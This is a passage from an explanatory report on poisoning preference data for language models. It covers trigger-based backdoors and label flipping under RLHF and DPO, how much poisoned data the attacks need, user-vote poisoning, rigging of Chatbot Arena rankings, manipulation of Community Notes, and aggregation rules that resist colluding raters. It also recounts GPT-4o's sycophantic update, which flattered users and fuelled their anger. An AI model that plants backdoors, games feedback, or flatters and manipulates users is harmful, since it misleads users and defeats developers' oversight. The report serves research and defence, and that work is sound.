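| Pathmanathan and colleagues, with a trigger | Add triggers and reverse labels | Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma (all 7B); Anthropic's dataset | 4–5% at random, about 0.5% if well chosen | Harmful answers when triggered | Yes |
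| Pathmanathan and colleagues, without a trigger | Reverse labels | Mistral (7B); Anthropic's dataset | 50% at random, 25% if well chosen | More harmful answers in general | Yes |
| Fu and colleagues | Edit preferred responses and add triggers | 22 models (0.5B–32B); Anthropic's dataset | 3% | Mentions rose by 1 to 82 percentage points | Yes, but very unevenly |

These shares are not prices that apply everywhere. With 3% of the data poisoned, changing only the trigger phrase altered the effect on Llama 3 from a 5-point rise in mentions of Tesla to a 97-point rise. Fu and colleagues also varied the share from 0.01% to 5% and concluded that even a little poisoned data can change behaviour dramatically. Their fitted curves suggest something less alarming for small shares. For Llama 3 and Tesla, the fraction of answers that mention the company is roughly:

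$$f \approx e^{143r - 7.4}$$

Here $r$ is the poisoned share. The curve gives about 0.1% of answers at a share of 0.5%, 4.5% at a share of 3%, and 78% at a share of 5%. It is only a rough guide, since one of the other fitted curves passes 100% before the share reaches 3%. Still, it describes an attack that has almost no effect at small shares and then strengthens quickly as the share grows, much like the backdoor in Rando and Tramèr's final models.

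### Why narrow attacks need less data

False labels are offset mainly by honest labels on similar prompts, so a small share of the whole dataset can be a large share of the labels relevant to the attacker's goal.

Suppose an attacker supplies 500 of 100,000 labels, and honest raters favour the better response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1. If the attacker spreads the false labels evenly, the gap falls to 0.98. If all 500 concern a subject with 1,500 honest labels, they make up a quarter of the labels on that subject and the gap there falls to 0.19. If all 500 are for comparisons containing a trigger that nobody else uses, the attacker has supplied every label for that trigger, and the reward model learns from them to score the worse response higher.

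Hiring more independent raters would dilute the false labels in the first two cases. It would do little in the third unless some of the new raters also judged the attacker's prompts, however different those raters were. Real models generalize from one kind of prompt to another, so honest labels still offer some resistance. The results of Pathmanathan and colleagues nevertheless fit this account, since a well-chosen attack needed about fifty times as much data without a trigger as with one.

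How much data an attacker needs also depends on the attacker's aim. Fu and colleagues tried to lower the quality of triggered answers by reversing labels in 5% of a second dataset. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but honesty scores never fell by more than 12. Superficial habits seem easier to change. When Wang and colleagues reversed 5% of labels to favour exclamation marks, the rate of exclamation marks in the poisoned model's responses rose from under 2% to 76%.

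An attack also works better if the model already does what the attacker wants sometimes. In the experiments by Baumgärtner and colleagues, every attack succeeded when the model mentioned the target as the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its responses before the reward model was used. Criticism was harder to instil than praise. In five of the attacks meant to instil criticism, the final model criticised its target in 3% of answers or fewer.

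### Is DPO easier to poison than a reward model?

A reward model on its own is easy to mislead. *SAFER*, a 2025 paper on safety in reward models, cites work by Wu and colleagues (2024) in which reversing 0.3% of labels was enough to do so. Rando and Tramèr found that the separate reinforcement-learning phase then weakens the effect. DPO has no such phase, so it may be more vulnerable.

When attackers pick comparisons at random, there is little sign that DPO and training with a separate reward model differ in how much data an attacker needs. Triggered attacks needed about 4–5% of the data with either method. When attackers could choose the most influential comparisons, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that they needed much less data to poison DPO, whereas Rando and Tramèr gained little in their reward models by poisoning only the most harmful conversations. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect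 that learning in two stages makes targeted attacks less effective, but they didn't test this directly.

Their figure of 0.5% also depends on favourable conditions that few raters could meet. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, Llama 2 scored 3.42 when the attacker selected which 0.5% of comparisons to poison, and 3.43 when 4% were poisoned at random. After two passes, it scored only 2.09 with the selected 0.5%, against 1.99 with a random 0.5%. The attacker also needed a copy of the victim model that had already been trained on clean data. The most influential comparisons mostly differed from one model to another, so practising on a public model would have helped only somewhat.

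A model trained with DPO to prefer a response may still rarely write it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs favoured answers that were negative about AI. The models learned to rank such answers higher, but this only partly carried over to the answers they wrote for new prompts, possibly because DPO trains on the difference between two responses. A model can widen that difference by making the rejected response less likely, without making the preferred one common. As with a reward model, a test of preferences can therefore overstate the effect users would see.

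### Does the share or the number of examples matter?

Collecting more honest labels makes an attack harder if the attacker must control a fixed share of the data, but not if a fixed number of labels is enough.

The best-known evidence for a fixed number comes from a study that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made models produce gibberish after a trigger. This held for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. But the study's main experiments concerned pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. They did not involve preference labels, so we can infer little from them about how many labels a dishonest rater would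 need.

Theory points towards the share for attacks without a trigger. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed DPO for a simplified model that scores responses by adding up fixed features. Each label pulls the model in some direction, and training settles where the pulls balance. Reversing one label changes the total pull by a fixed amount, which is at most 2β, where β is the drift penalty. Let $g$ be the pull that the clean data would exert on a model that already behaved as the attacker wished. To hold the model there, the attacker must cancel that pull, so the number of reversals must be at least:

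$$\text{reversals} \geq \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

Doubling the number of honest labels roughly doubles $g$, so the attacker must reverse about twice as many labels, but the required share stays the same. Yang and colleagues also cite a result by Nika and colleagues (2025) that the number of new comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

A trigger could change this, because honestly labeled examples that never contain it have little effect on what the model does when it is present. Collecting more of them may therefore not make the attack much harder. If so, the number of poisoned examples could matter more for backdoors, as it did in the pretraining study, while their share of the data could matter more for other attacks. Yang and colleagues' tests can't settle the question, because they reversed 7 of 50 comparisons and 10 of 401, and the researchers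 had picked targets they knew those reversals would reach.

The larger experiments only hint at whether the share or the number of poisoned prompts matters more. Rando and Tramèr found that two passes over data with 3% poisoned had less effect than one pass over data with 5% poisoned, although the two passes exposed the model to more poisoned prompts in total. They took this as a sign that the share matters more, but training twice on the same 1,300 prompts may have less effect than training once on 2,600 different ones.

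Baumgärtner and colleagues added 2,000 poisoned comparisons to a dataset of 44,000 and 3,500 to one of 349,000. The poisoned reward models preferred the attacker's response to the original favourite about equally often, in 88% and 90% of cases, even though the poisoned share was more than four times smaller in the second dataset. This could suggest that the share matters little, but the attacker had less to change in the second dataset, because clean reward models trained on it already preferred such responses 65% of the time, compared with 22% for the first.

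In a dataset of a million comparisons, an attacker who needed 0.5% of the labels would have to control 5,000, whereas the 212 that backdoored Rando and Tramèr's reward models would be about 0.02%. A direct test of whether the share or the number matters would keep those 212 labels fixed and add honest ones until the backdoor disappeared.

### How far do the results apply to current models?

The newest models in the table, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Phi-3.5-mini, date from 2024, and the experiments on them used DPO. None is close to the leading models of 2026. The finding that an attacker must control about 5% of labels for a backdoor to survive reinforcement learning comes from experiments on Llama 2, a 2023 model.

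Newer and larger models were not reliably safer. With 3% of the data poisoned, mentions rose by an average of 31 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, 78 for the 14-billion model and 54 for the 32-billion model. They rose by 18 points for Llama 3.1, compared with 43 for Llama 3, and barely changed for two Yi models. Fu and colleagues could not explain why some models were resistant, so a developer would have to test its own models.

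Researchers also simulated the attackers, by altering finished datasets. Some of these simulated attackers could choose the best labels to reverse using knowledge no rater would have. But a real rater can adapt to the model's responses over weeks of work, which is impossible with a finished dataset. Rando and Tramèr warn that their results might differ if the developer collected labels on its own model's responses during training, and that quality control could become harder if developers trained on feedback from millions of untrusted users.

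Few of the experiments included the checks a developer might use. Wang and colleagues discarded the 5% of examples that fitted the reward model worst. The poisoned model's answers were still longer on 65% of prompts, and the share rated harmful rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested several ways to detect poisoned comparisons by their effect on training. The best caught about 60% of the carefully chosen ones but missed most of the random ones. None of these filters used information about who had produced the data. None of the experiments tested gold questions, a second rater for each comparison, or a search for unusual phrases that recur in one person's prompts. Researchers are also working on more robust training. For example, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a method that removes or gives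 less weight to the comparisons whose reversal would do most damage.

One promising check depends on where the data comes from. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among responses from models that had learned from poisoned examples. Early in training, the reward model seldom picked the responses the attacker wanted, but it did pick them once they had become the majority. A developer could therefore buy example responses and preference labels from different vendors, so that an attacker would have to control both to get the full effect.

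## What happens when any user can submit feedback?

Developers choose which vendors and raters to pay, but many chatbots also let any user give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The users of a popular chatbot live in many countries, work for different employers and mostly never meet, so they ought to be harder to capture than a vendor's workforce. But nobody selects them, so an attacker can join. Researchers have studied how well such crowds resist manipulation in three settings: chatbot feedback, a website that ranks AI models by vote, and the fact-checking system on the social network X. Most of the evidence comes from simulations or replays, in which researchers add votes to a copy of real records.

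### Can one user change a chatbot for everyone?

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) simulated an attacker who, like an ordinary user, could write prompts and vote on responses but not edit them. The attacker got the model to state a falsehood some of the time and upvoted it whenever it did. The researchers then trained the model on these votes, together with a public dataset that stood in for other users' feedback. They used KTO, a method similar to DPO that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on single responses instead of comparisons between pairs.

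In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples for Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often the trained model chose or gave the attacker's answer to ordinary questions.

| What the attacker planted | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented things, such as an animal called a "wag" | 51–65%, up from 5% | Little or no effect |
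| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Little or no effect |
| Code with a security flaw | 53% | 60% |

The attack changed which of two answers the model picked, but it mostly failed to make the model state false facts in open answers, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 of 10,000 examples poisoned, 16% of answers contained the planted claim. The insecure code did appear in open answers, perhaps because the model could already write it. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the attack.

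Hillel and colleagues also tested whether honest feedback dilutes the attack. With 100 poisoned examples about financial news and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the falsehood 73% of the time. They conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, and suggest that the ordinary feedback did little to counteract the attack because most of it was unrelated. On a live service, other users would also ask about the stock market, and their votes might counteract the poisoned feedback.

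Some commercial developers also train on users' votes, but this setup was much easier to attack. The votes were the only training signal, the model was small, and nothing limited or filtered what one person submitted. The result also depended on the training method. With DPO, Hillel and colleagues report effects of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. A developer could count at most ten votes per account on any subject, so an attacker would need 20 accounts to have 200 votes counted. That would stop a casual saboteur, but not someone running many fake accounts (a Sybil attack).

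### Rigging the rankings at Chatbot Arena

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) enter a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site then reveals the names and ranks the models by applying to the votes the same Bradley-Terry formula that turns preference labels into reward scores. A high rank brings publicity and can influence customers and investors, so developers have a motive to cheat.

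Hiding the models' names should stop people from voting for a favourite, but it offers weak protection. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could tell whether a response came from a particular model more than 95% of the time. They then replayed 1.7 million real votes and added false ones. Six of the eight one-place moves they tested among the top five models took fewer than 1,000 false votes, and the other two took 1,236 and 3,125. Moving the fifth model to first place took 3,127. But the site picks which models to show, so the attacker would have had to submit about 206,000 prompts to see the target model often enough.

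An attacker can also use comparisons that don't include the model they want to promote. Suppose that model, A, ranks just below model C. Whenever C appears against a third model, a vote for the third model lowers C's score and helps A overtake it. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that, with 20,000 comparisons, this raised the average gain from four places to about ten. The main test assumed that the attacker always knew which models had written the responses. In a smaller and more realistic replay with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places.

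Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tried three kinds of manipulation on a replay of about 100,000 votes for 55 models.

| Replay | What the attacker added | Effect on the chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 1.7 million votes | 3,127 false votes, from 206,000 prompts | Fifth place to first |
| Min and colleagues, 1.7 million votes | 20,000 votes on any models | Up about 10 places on average |
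| Fleisig and colleagues, 100,000 votes | Up to 10,000 votes on any models | Up by as many as 20 places |
| Fleisig and colleagues, 100,000 votes | Up to 10,000 honest votes on favourable prompts | Up by as many as 15 places |
| Fleisig and colleagues, 100,000 votes | Up to 10 copies of another model | Up by as many as 15 places |

Combining favourable prompts with copied models raised one model by 45 places.

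The attack with honest votes is the hardest to police. The attacker writes prompts that suit the chosen model and then votes for the better response. One model rose from 33rd place to 18th on prompts in Hungarian. A check for dishonest votes would not detect this attack, because every vote is a fair judgment of the two responses. Paid raters who write their own prompts could use the same attack.

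A larger crowd does help here. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total. In their replay, moving a model up two or three places took under 2% of the votes. On LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes, 2% would be over 100,000. The difference from Hillel's result makes sense because all the votes at an arena go into a few hundred scores, so honest votes directly oppose false ones, whereas most feedback on a chatbot concerns something other than the attacker's subject.

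Still, it takes a very large number of honest votes to undo an attack. When Min and colleagues added 100,000 honest votes to the replay, the attacker lost only about one place.

### What would make rigging harder?

Huang and colleagues estimate an attacker's costs with a simple formula:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{N}{m}\,c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{prompt}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts the attacker must submit and $m$ is the number allowed per account. The other terms are the costs of an account, of each prompt, and of a detector that recognises the chosen model. Without defences, the first two terms are close to zero and the attack costs about $440. Requiring a login makes accounts more expensive, a rate limit lowers $m$, and a CAPTCHA adds a small cost to each prompt. Refusing repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per prompt, because the attacker would need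 a new detector for each one. For the 206,000 prompts in the earlier example, that comes to roughly $450,000.

Searching for suspicious voters worked less well. Huang and colleagues compared each user's choices with those of normal users, which caught crude attackers but missed those who voted like everyone else on models they weren't targeting. Min and colleagues discarded votes that went against a strong favourite, but their attacker still gained six or seven places under the strictest setting. Fleisig and colleagues changed the ranking formula so that wins by weak models counted for less. The largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly.

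Even with all these defences, a rich attacker could hire many real people to vote. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that stopping this would be almost impossible.

No published attack on the live site matches these replays. When Huang's paper appeared in January 2025, Chatbot Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings. It already used bot detection and rate limits, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs.

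Arena votes can also become training data. LMArena publishes some of them, and anyone can train a reward model on the 100,000 that Fleisig and colleagues used. They also cite *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 critique arguing that some developers get more data than others by testing models on the site before release. The extent of that problem is disputed. It is unclear how many arena votes are used to train commercial models, and none of the three replay studies trained a model on rigged votes.

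### Rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, gives more credit to notes supported by people with different views, whereas an arena counts every vote equally. Contributors write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Meta uses the same core algorithm, and TikTok and Google have launched similar systems.

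The algorithm tries to explain every rating as a sum of four parts:

$$\text{rating} \approx \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The first term, $\mu$, is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is how generous this rater is, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note itself is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, $f_u$, by the note's slant, $f_n$, so it is positive when they match and negative when they clash. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics. X publishes a note only if $i_n$ exceeds about 0.4.

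Suppose there are two camps of equally generous raters, with viewpoints of +0.5 and −0.5, and that $\mu$ is 0.2. A thousand people in the first camp rate a note helpful, and ten in the second rate it unhelpful. The average rating is 0.99, but the best explanation is a strong slant:

$$0.2 + i_n + 0.5 f_n = 1 \qquad 0.2 + i_n - 0.5 f_n = 0$$

These equations give $f_n = 1$ and $i_n = 0.3$, so the note stays hidden. Another thousand supporters from the first camp would not change that. If 80% of each camp rated a different note helpful and the rest rated it unhelpful, its slant would be zero and its helpfulness 0.6, so X would publish it. (The real algorithm also pulls its estimates towards zero, which this example ignores.)

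An attacker therefore gains little from many accounts that all hold the same views. But the algorithm infers each account's viewpoint from its past ratings, and one person can give different accounts different rating histories. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 such accounts, each rating 100 existing notes, and the algorithm placed them across most of the range of viewpoints. The researchers then calculated how many ratings from well-placed accounts it would take to get real notes published. Among notes with at least ten ratings and below-average helpfulness scores, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten more ratings.

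One person can control accounts that have a long record of disagreeing with each other, so low correlation between raters does not prove that different people control them.

*Gaming Consensus* covers only the core calculation of Community Notes, and several of the researchers behind it work on that system. The live system also checks for groups of accounts that rate together, and it gathers more ratings before confirming some decisions. X has since deployed changes to counter this attack. The replay shows a weakness in the formula, but not how often anyone could have exploited it on X.

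### Biased and coordinated raters

Someone who wants to keep notes hidden faces a different task. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were truly helpful. Their standard simulation had 10,750 raters, 20,000 notes and about 1.8 million ratings.

The algorithm made many errors even when all raters were honest. In most conditions, it left over 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. When raters varied widely in generosity, it missed more than 80%. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful. In a smaller test where every rater judged every note, it missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes, so a shortage of ratings per note is probably a large part of the problem.

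The researchers then added saboteurs who rated helpful notes as unhelpful. Once saboteurs made up about 12% of raters, the algorithm published no helpful notes, even though the saboteurs did not coordinate. X filters out raters whose ratings match the final decisions less than two thirds of the time. The filter worked while saboteurs were rare, but a large enough minority could change the final decisions, and then the filter no longer marked them as unreliable.

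A coordinated group that attacked only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of that side's helpful notes, and the other side's notes were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could be enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes. The attack would be visible in the share of targeted notes that X published, which fell from about 20% to 1%. But an operator could notice the drop only if it could tell which side each note belonged to, and the algorithm's estimates of slant became less accurate under attack.

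These percentages apply to saboteurs spread across thousands of notes. A group targeting a single note could concentrate its ratings there and would need far fewer people overall, as in the replay by Selvam and colleagues.

### A version that gives careful raters more weight

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose adding one number for each rater:

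$$\text{rating} \approx \mu + i_u + q_u\, i_n + f_u f_n$$

The new term, $q_u$, measures how closely a person's ratings follow the estimated helpfulness of notes, after allowing for their viewpoint. Someone who votes at random or purely by political side gets a low value and has less influence on whether a note appears, but a careful partisan can keep a high value. Fitted to 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, the model gave the median rater a weight of about 1 and the bottom 1% weights below 0.48.

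They tested the method by adding simulated attacks to those real ratings. Raters who voted at random, voted by political side or always voted "helpful" received average weights of 0.48 to 0.62, compared with 1.00 to 1.12 for honest raters. Coordinated attacks, in which groups of 10 to 80 established raters marked down good notes from the other side, were harder to contain. Measured by the square of how far the scores moved, the new version reduced the damage by 8–39%, which is a reduction of about 4–22% in the distance itself.

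The protection was modest partly because these attackers had earned normal weights through their earlier ratings. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately build influence by rating honestly for a while, then use it on a few targets. A large group could also shift the estimates of helpfulness that the algorithm uses to judge everyone. Even without an attack, however, the proposed version needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard one to reach the same accuracy.

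### When the whole crowd leans one way

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, because the model had become too eager to please, although nobody had attacked it. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes the sycophancy of a ChatGPT update to users' votes. The company trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Like paid raters, users sometimes prefer agreeable responses, so their votes probably made the model more sycophantic.

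The evidence for this explanation is limited. OpenAI called it an early assessment, and the company had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. It did not publish a test that removed only the votes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

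If OpenAI is right, its users' independence gave no protection, because averaging the votes of millions of strangers preserves any preference they share. Limiting votes per account or searching for coordinated groups would not have helped either, because the votes were genuine.

OpenAI tested the update on a small number of additional users before launch, but this did not reveal the problem because they seemed to like the new version. These testers presumably shared the bias of the users whose votes had trained the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no formal test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable user data more. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a launch.

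The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem from early usage and feedback, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It could react so quickly because the change affected conversations on almost any subject. If votes had shifted the model's answers about a single company or politician, far fewer users would have seen the change, and it might have lasted much longer.

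## Can the way ratings are combined make up for collusion?

A developer that cannot be sure its raters are independent can still limit what colluders achieve by choosing a good rule for combining labels. But every such rule needs something the colluders don't control, such as an honest majority or a few answers the developer has checked itself. Rules that check raters against one another also need several labels per comparison, and most preference data has only one.

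### Majority votes and gold questions

The simplest rule is a majority vote, which treats all raters as equally able (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021, *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*). It also relies on raters making mistakes independently, so a bloc can win with well under half the votes. If three of nine raters agree to always choose the wrong response, at least five of the other six must be right to outvote them. If those six are each independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 42% of the time, compared with 90% for nine independent raters with that accuracy.

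Gold questions, which are test items with known answers, give the developer evidence about each rater that does not depend on the other raters. The developer can then drop raters who fail too many. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) note that gold questions do not suit open-ended tasks with several equally good answers.

A rater who lies on only one subject can also pass. If that subject makes up 2% of the work and the developer mixes in 50 gold questions at random, the chance that none of them concerns the subject is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. Even if one does, a single wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. The developer would do better to write gold questions on subjects that someone might want to manipulate, though it has to guess which those are.

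### Estimating each rater's reliability

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate raters' reliability without gold questions. It describes each rater by a table of how often they give each answer when a particular answer is correct. The method usually starts from the majority vote, treats those labels as correct, and estimates each rater's table from them. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

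In a simplified version, both answers are equally likely and each rater has a single accuracy, $a$. A rater's vote then has the weight:

$$w = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

A rater who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If the first chooses response A and two of the weaker raters choose B, the method gives A an 89% chance of being correct, whereas a majority vote would choose B. A consistent liar who is right only 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39, so the method reverses their votes, which makes them as useful as those of an honest rater who is right 80% of the time.

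The method assumes that raters' errors are independent given the right answer, and that each rater's error pattern is the same on every item. Selective lying breaks the second assumption. A rater who is right on 70% of ordinary comparisons but always lies on a subject that makes up 2% of the work has an overall accuracy of 68.6%, so the method still gives their answers on that subject almost full weight.

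Newer versions also estimate how difficult each item is. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, tested several on six datasets with known answers and found them more stable than most alternatives, though not always the most accurate. Some of these models fit the votes equally well if every inferred label is reversed and every accuracy $a$ becomes $1-a$, so the fit alone can't show which set of labels is correct.

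Wullschleger and colleagues start from the majority vote to choose between the two. In *BayesJudge*, a model for pairwise preferences, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) instead assume from the outset that trained raters are usually right. Both choices make sense when raters are careless, but could favour the wrong answers if colluders controlled the majority.

### Why colluders can look reliable

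Suppose five people label the same comparisons. Three are honest, and each is right 70% of the time, with errors independent of the others'. The other two toss one coin for each comparison and both answer according to the result, so they are right half the time.

The majority of the five is right about 66% of the time. Each colluder matches it 82% of the time, because the other colluder always gives the same label, while each honest rater matches it only 69% of the time. The simplified Dawid-Skene method therefore gives each colluder a weight of 1.48 and each honest rater 0.78, so the two colluders outweigh all three honest raters by 2.97 to 2.33. If the method keeps only the more likely label each time, the colluders' shared coin flip decides every label from then on, which makes the colluders appear to be 100% accurate and the honest raters appear to be guessing.

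A simple majority vote among the three honest raters would have been right 78% of the time. Collecting more labels from the same five people would not help, because the model can only treat constant agreement between two raters as a sign that both know the right answer. Shared bias can cause the same error without any collusion. Better weighting also barely helped Kohli's nine AI judges, whose errors were strongly correlated.

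Traganitis and Giannakis treat unusual patterns of agreement as evidence against raters. In the example, two honest raters agree on 58% of comparisons, while the colluders agree on all of them. If honest raters err independently, their individual error patterns determine how often each pair should agree, and Traganitis and Giannakis look for the group whose agreement rates fit this rule. When there are two possible answers, their method needs at least five honest raters. It can tolerate many adversaries if they do not base their answers on those of the honest raters.

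After sorting raters into two groups, the developer can tell which group is honest only by knowing that a particular rater is trustworthy or by assuming that most raters are honest.

### What have simulations tested?

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) simulated people rating several AI systems, with up to 40% of the raters adversarial. Its method estimates raters' error patterns as Dawid-Skene does, but gives partial credit when the right label is uncertain. The table shows the typical error in a system's score, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

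| Adversarial raters | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 40% | 9.2 | 5.9 | 7.4 |

Modelling the raters clearly helped, although the majority vote still ranked the systems with 98.8% accuracy when 40% of raters were adversarial. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that their model assumes raters' errors are independent, and that shared biases or social influence would violate this assumption.

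*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulated spammers and colluders who supplied up to 50% of labels. The spammers answered at random, while the colluders all gave the same randomly chosen answer. A weighted vote held up better than a simple majority, especially against the colluders. However, the simulated attackers labelled every item, and the weighting gives less influence to people who label a lot. Colluders who labelled only a few items on their chosen subject might keep more influence.

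Most simulations of this kind have adversaries answer randomly or follow a fixed pattern, but a planned attack can do more damage with fewer people. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) tested an attack designed to defeat rules that weight raters by reliability. The 38 workers scored the sentiment of 700 documents from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per document. When 10% of workers were malicious, the average error under one such rule reached 93.69, almost half the length of the scale. Two more robust rules, one based on medians, substantially reduced the error. An attacker who can only choose between two responses has less room to distort the result, because no vote can be more extreme than any other.

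### What if honest raters are outnumbered?

Some rules for combining ratings have a guarantee against colluders who plan. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2025) considered colluders who know both the right answer and everyone else's reports. They showed that, by one common measure of error, the best rule is to discard the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest reports and average the rest, where $k$ is the number of colluders. If seven of ten raters choose A and $k$ is two, five votes for A and one for B remain, so the estimated probability of A rises from 70% to 83%.

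Trimming discards equal numbers of votes from both sides, so it cannot change which response has more votes or restore a majority that colluders have overturned. The extra error that Guo and Kong allow for grows roughly in proportion to $\gamma/(1-2\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the colluders' share. This ratio is 0.125 at a share of 10% and 4.5 at 45%, and it grows without limit as the share approaches one half. Their proof stops applying at some share below one half, which depends on how informative the honest reports are.

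Steinhardt and colleagues showed that a developer can tolerate collusion by more than half of the raters if it checks some items itself. In their setting, people rate many items and the developer wants to select the best ones. A share α of the raters is reliable, meaning their ratings match the developer's on average and their errors are independent. The other raters may collude, knowing fully how the reliable ones behave.

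Let β be the share of items that the developer wants to select, and let ε be the loss in average quality that it will accept, on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal numbers of raters and items, each rater scores $k$ randomly assigned items and the developer scores $k_0$. For some constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, it is enough that:

$$k \ge \frac{C_1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\,\epsilon^4} \qquad k_0 \ge \frac{C_2\,\ln\!\big(1/(\alpha\beta\epsilon)\big)}{\beta\,\epsilon^2}$$

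The developer can then select items whose average quality is within ε of that of the best possible selection, with at least 99% probability. Neither the developer's workload nor each rater's grows with the size of the project. If there are more items than raters, each rater must do proportionally more, but the developer's workload stays the same.

The method works because reliable raters broadly agree on which items are best, so they form one large group. If a quarter of all raters are reliable, there can be at most four separate groups of that size. The developer compares each group's ratings with its own scores and trusts the group that matches best. Since two raters may not have rated any of the same items, the method must first infer each rater's likely favourites from the pattern of all the ratings.

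The developer needs its own scores when fewer than half the raters are reliable. Suppose that 30% are honest and a captor controls the rest. The captor could have another 30% rate as the honest raters do, but with the scores shuffled among the items, so that some poor items receive the scores that good ones deserve. The two groups would be the same size, and members of each would agree with one another equally often, so the developer couldn't tell from the ratings alone which group was honest. If more than half the raters were honest, no dishonest group could be as large.

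Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the way ratings are combined can make up for collusion, but they did not prove that doing so is practical. Suppose a quarter of raters are reliable, and the developer wants the best tenth of items and accepts a loss of 0.1. If both constants in their bounds were 1, the developer would have to score about 6,000 items and each rater 6.4 million. The true constants could be quite different, and the raters' workload is probably higher than necessary, but the developer's is close to the minimum.

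The guarantee also has gaps that matter for capture. It covers only average quality, so an attacker who cares about just 1% of the selected items could succeed on all of them without exceeding a tolerance of 0.1. It requires random assignment, which is absent when raters write their own prompts, as Anthropic's did in 2022. If the honest raters share a bias that the developer lacks, they may not count as reliable.

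### Raters who lie to get their way

A rater may also exaggerate real preferences to influence the final model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for raters whose preferences are weighted sums of known features. The following example is from that paper, with names added for the features.

Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both, while response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. The raters' average satisfaction is 0.5 with A and 0.375 with B, so a method that maximises the average picks A. Now suppose the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. Their reported satisfaction with A falls to 0, which lowers A's average to 0.25, and the method picks B. The first rater's actual satisfaction rises by 0.25 and the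 second's falls by 0.5.

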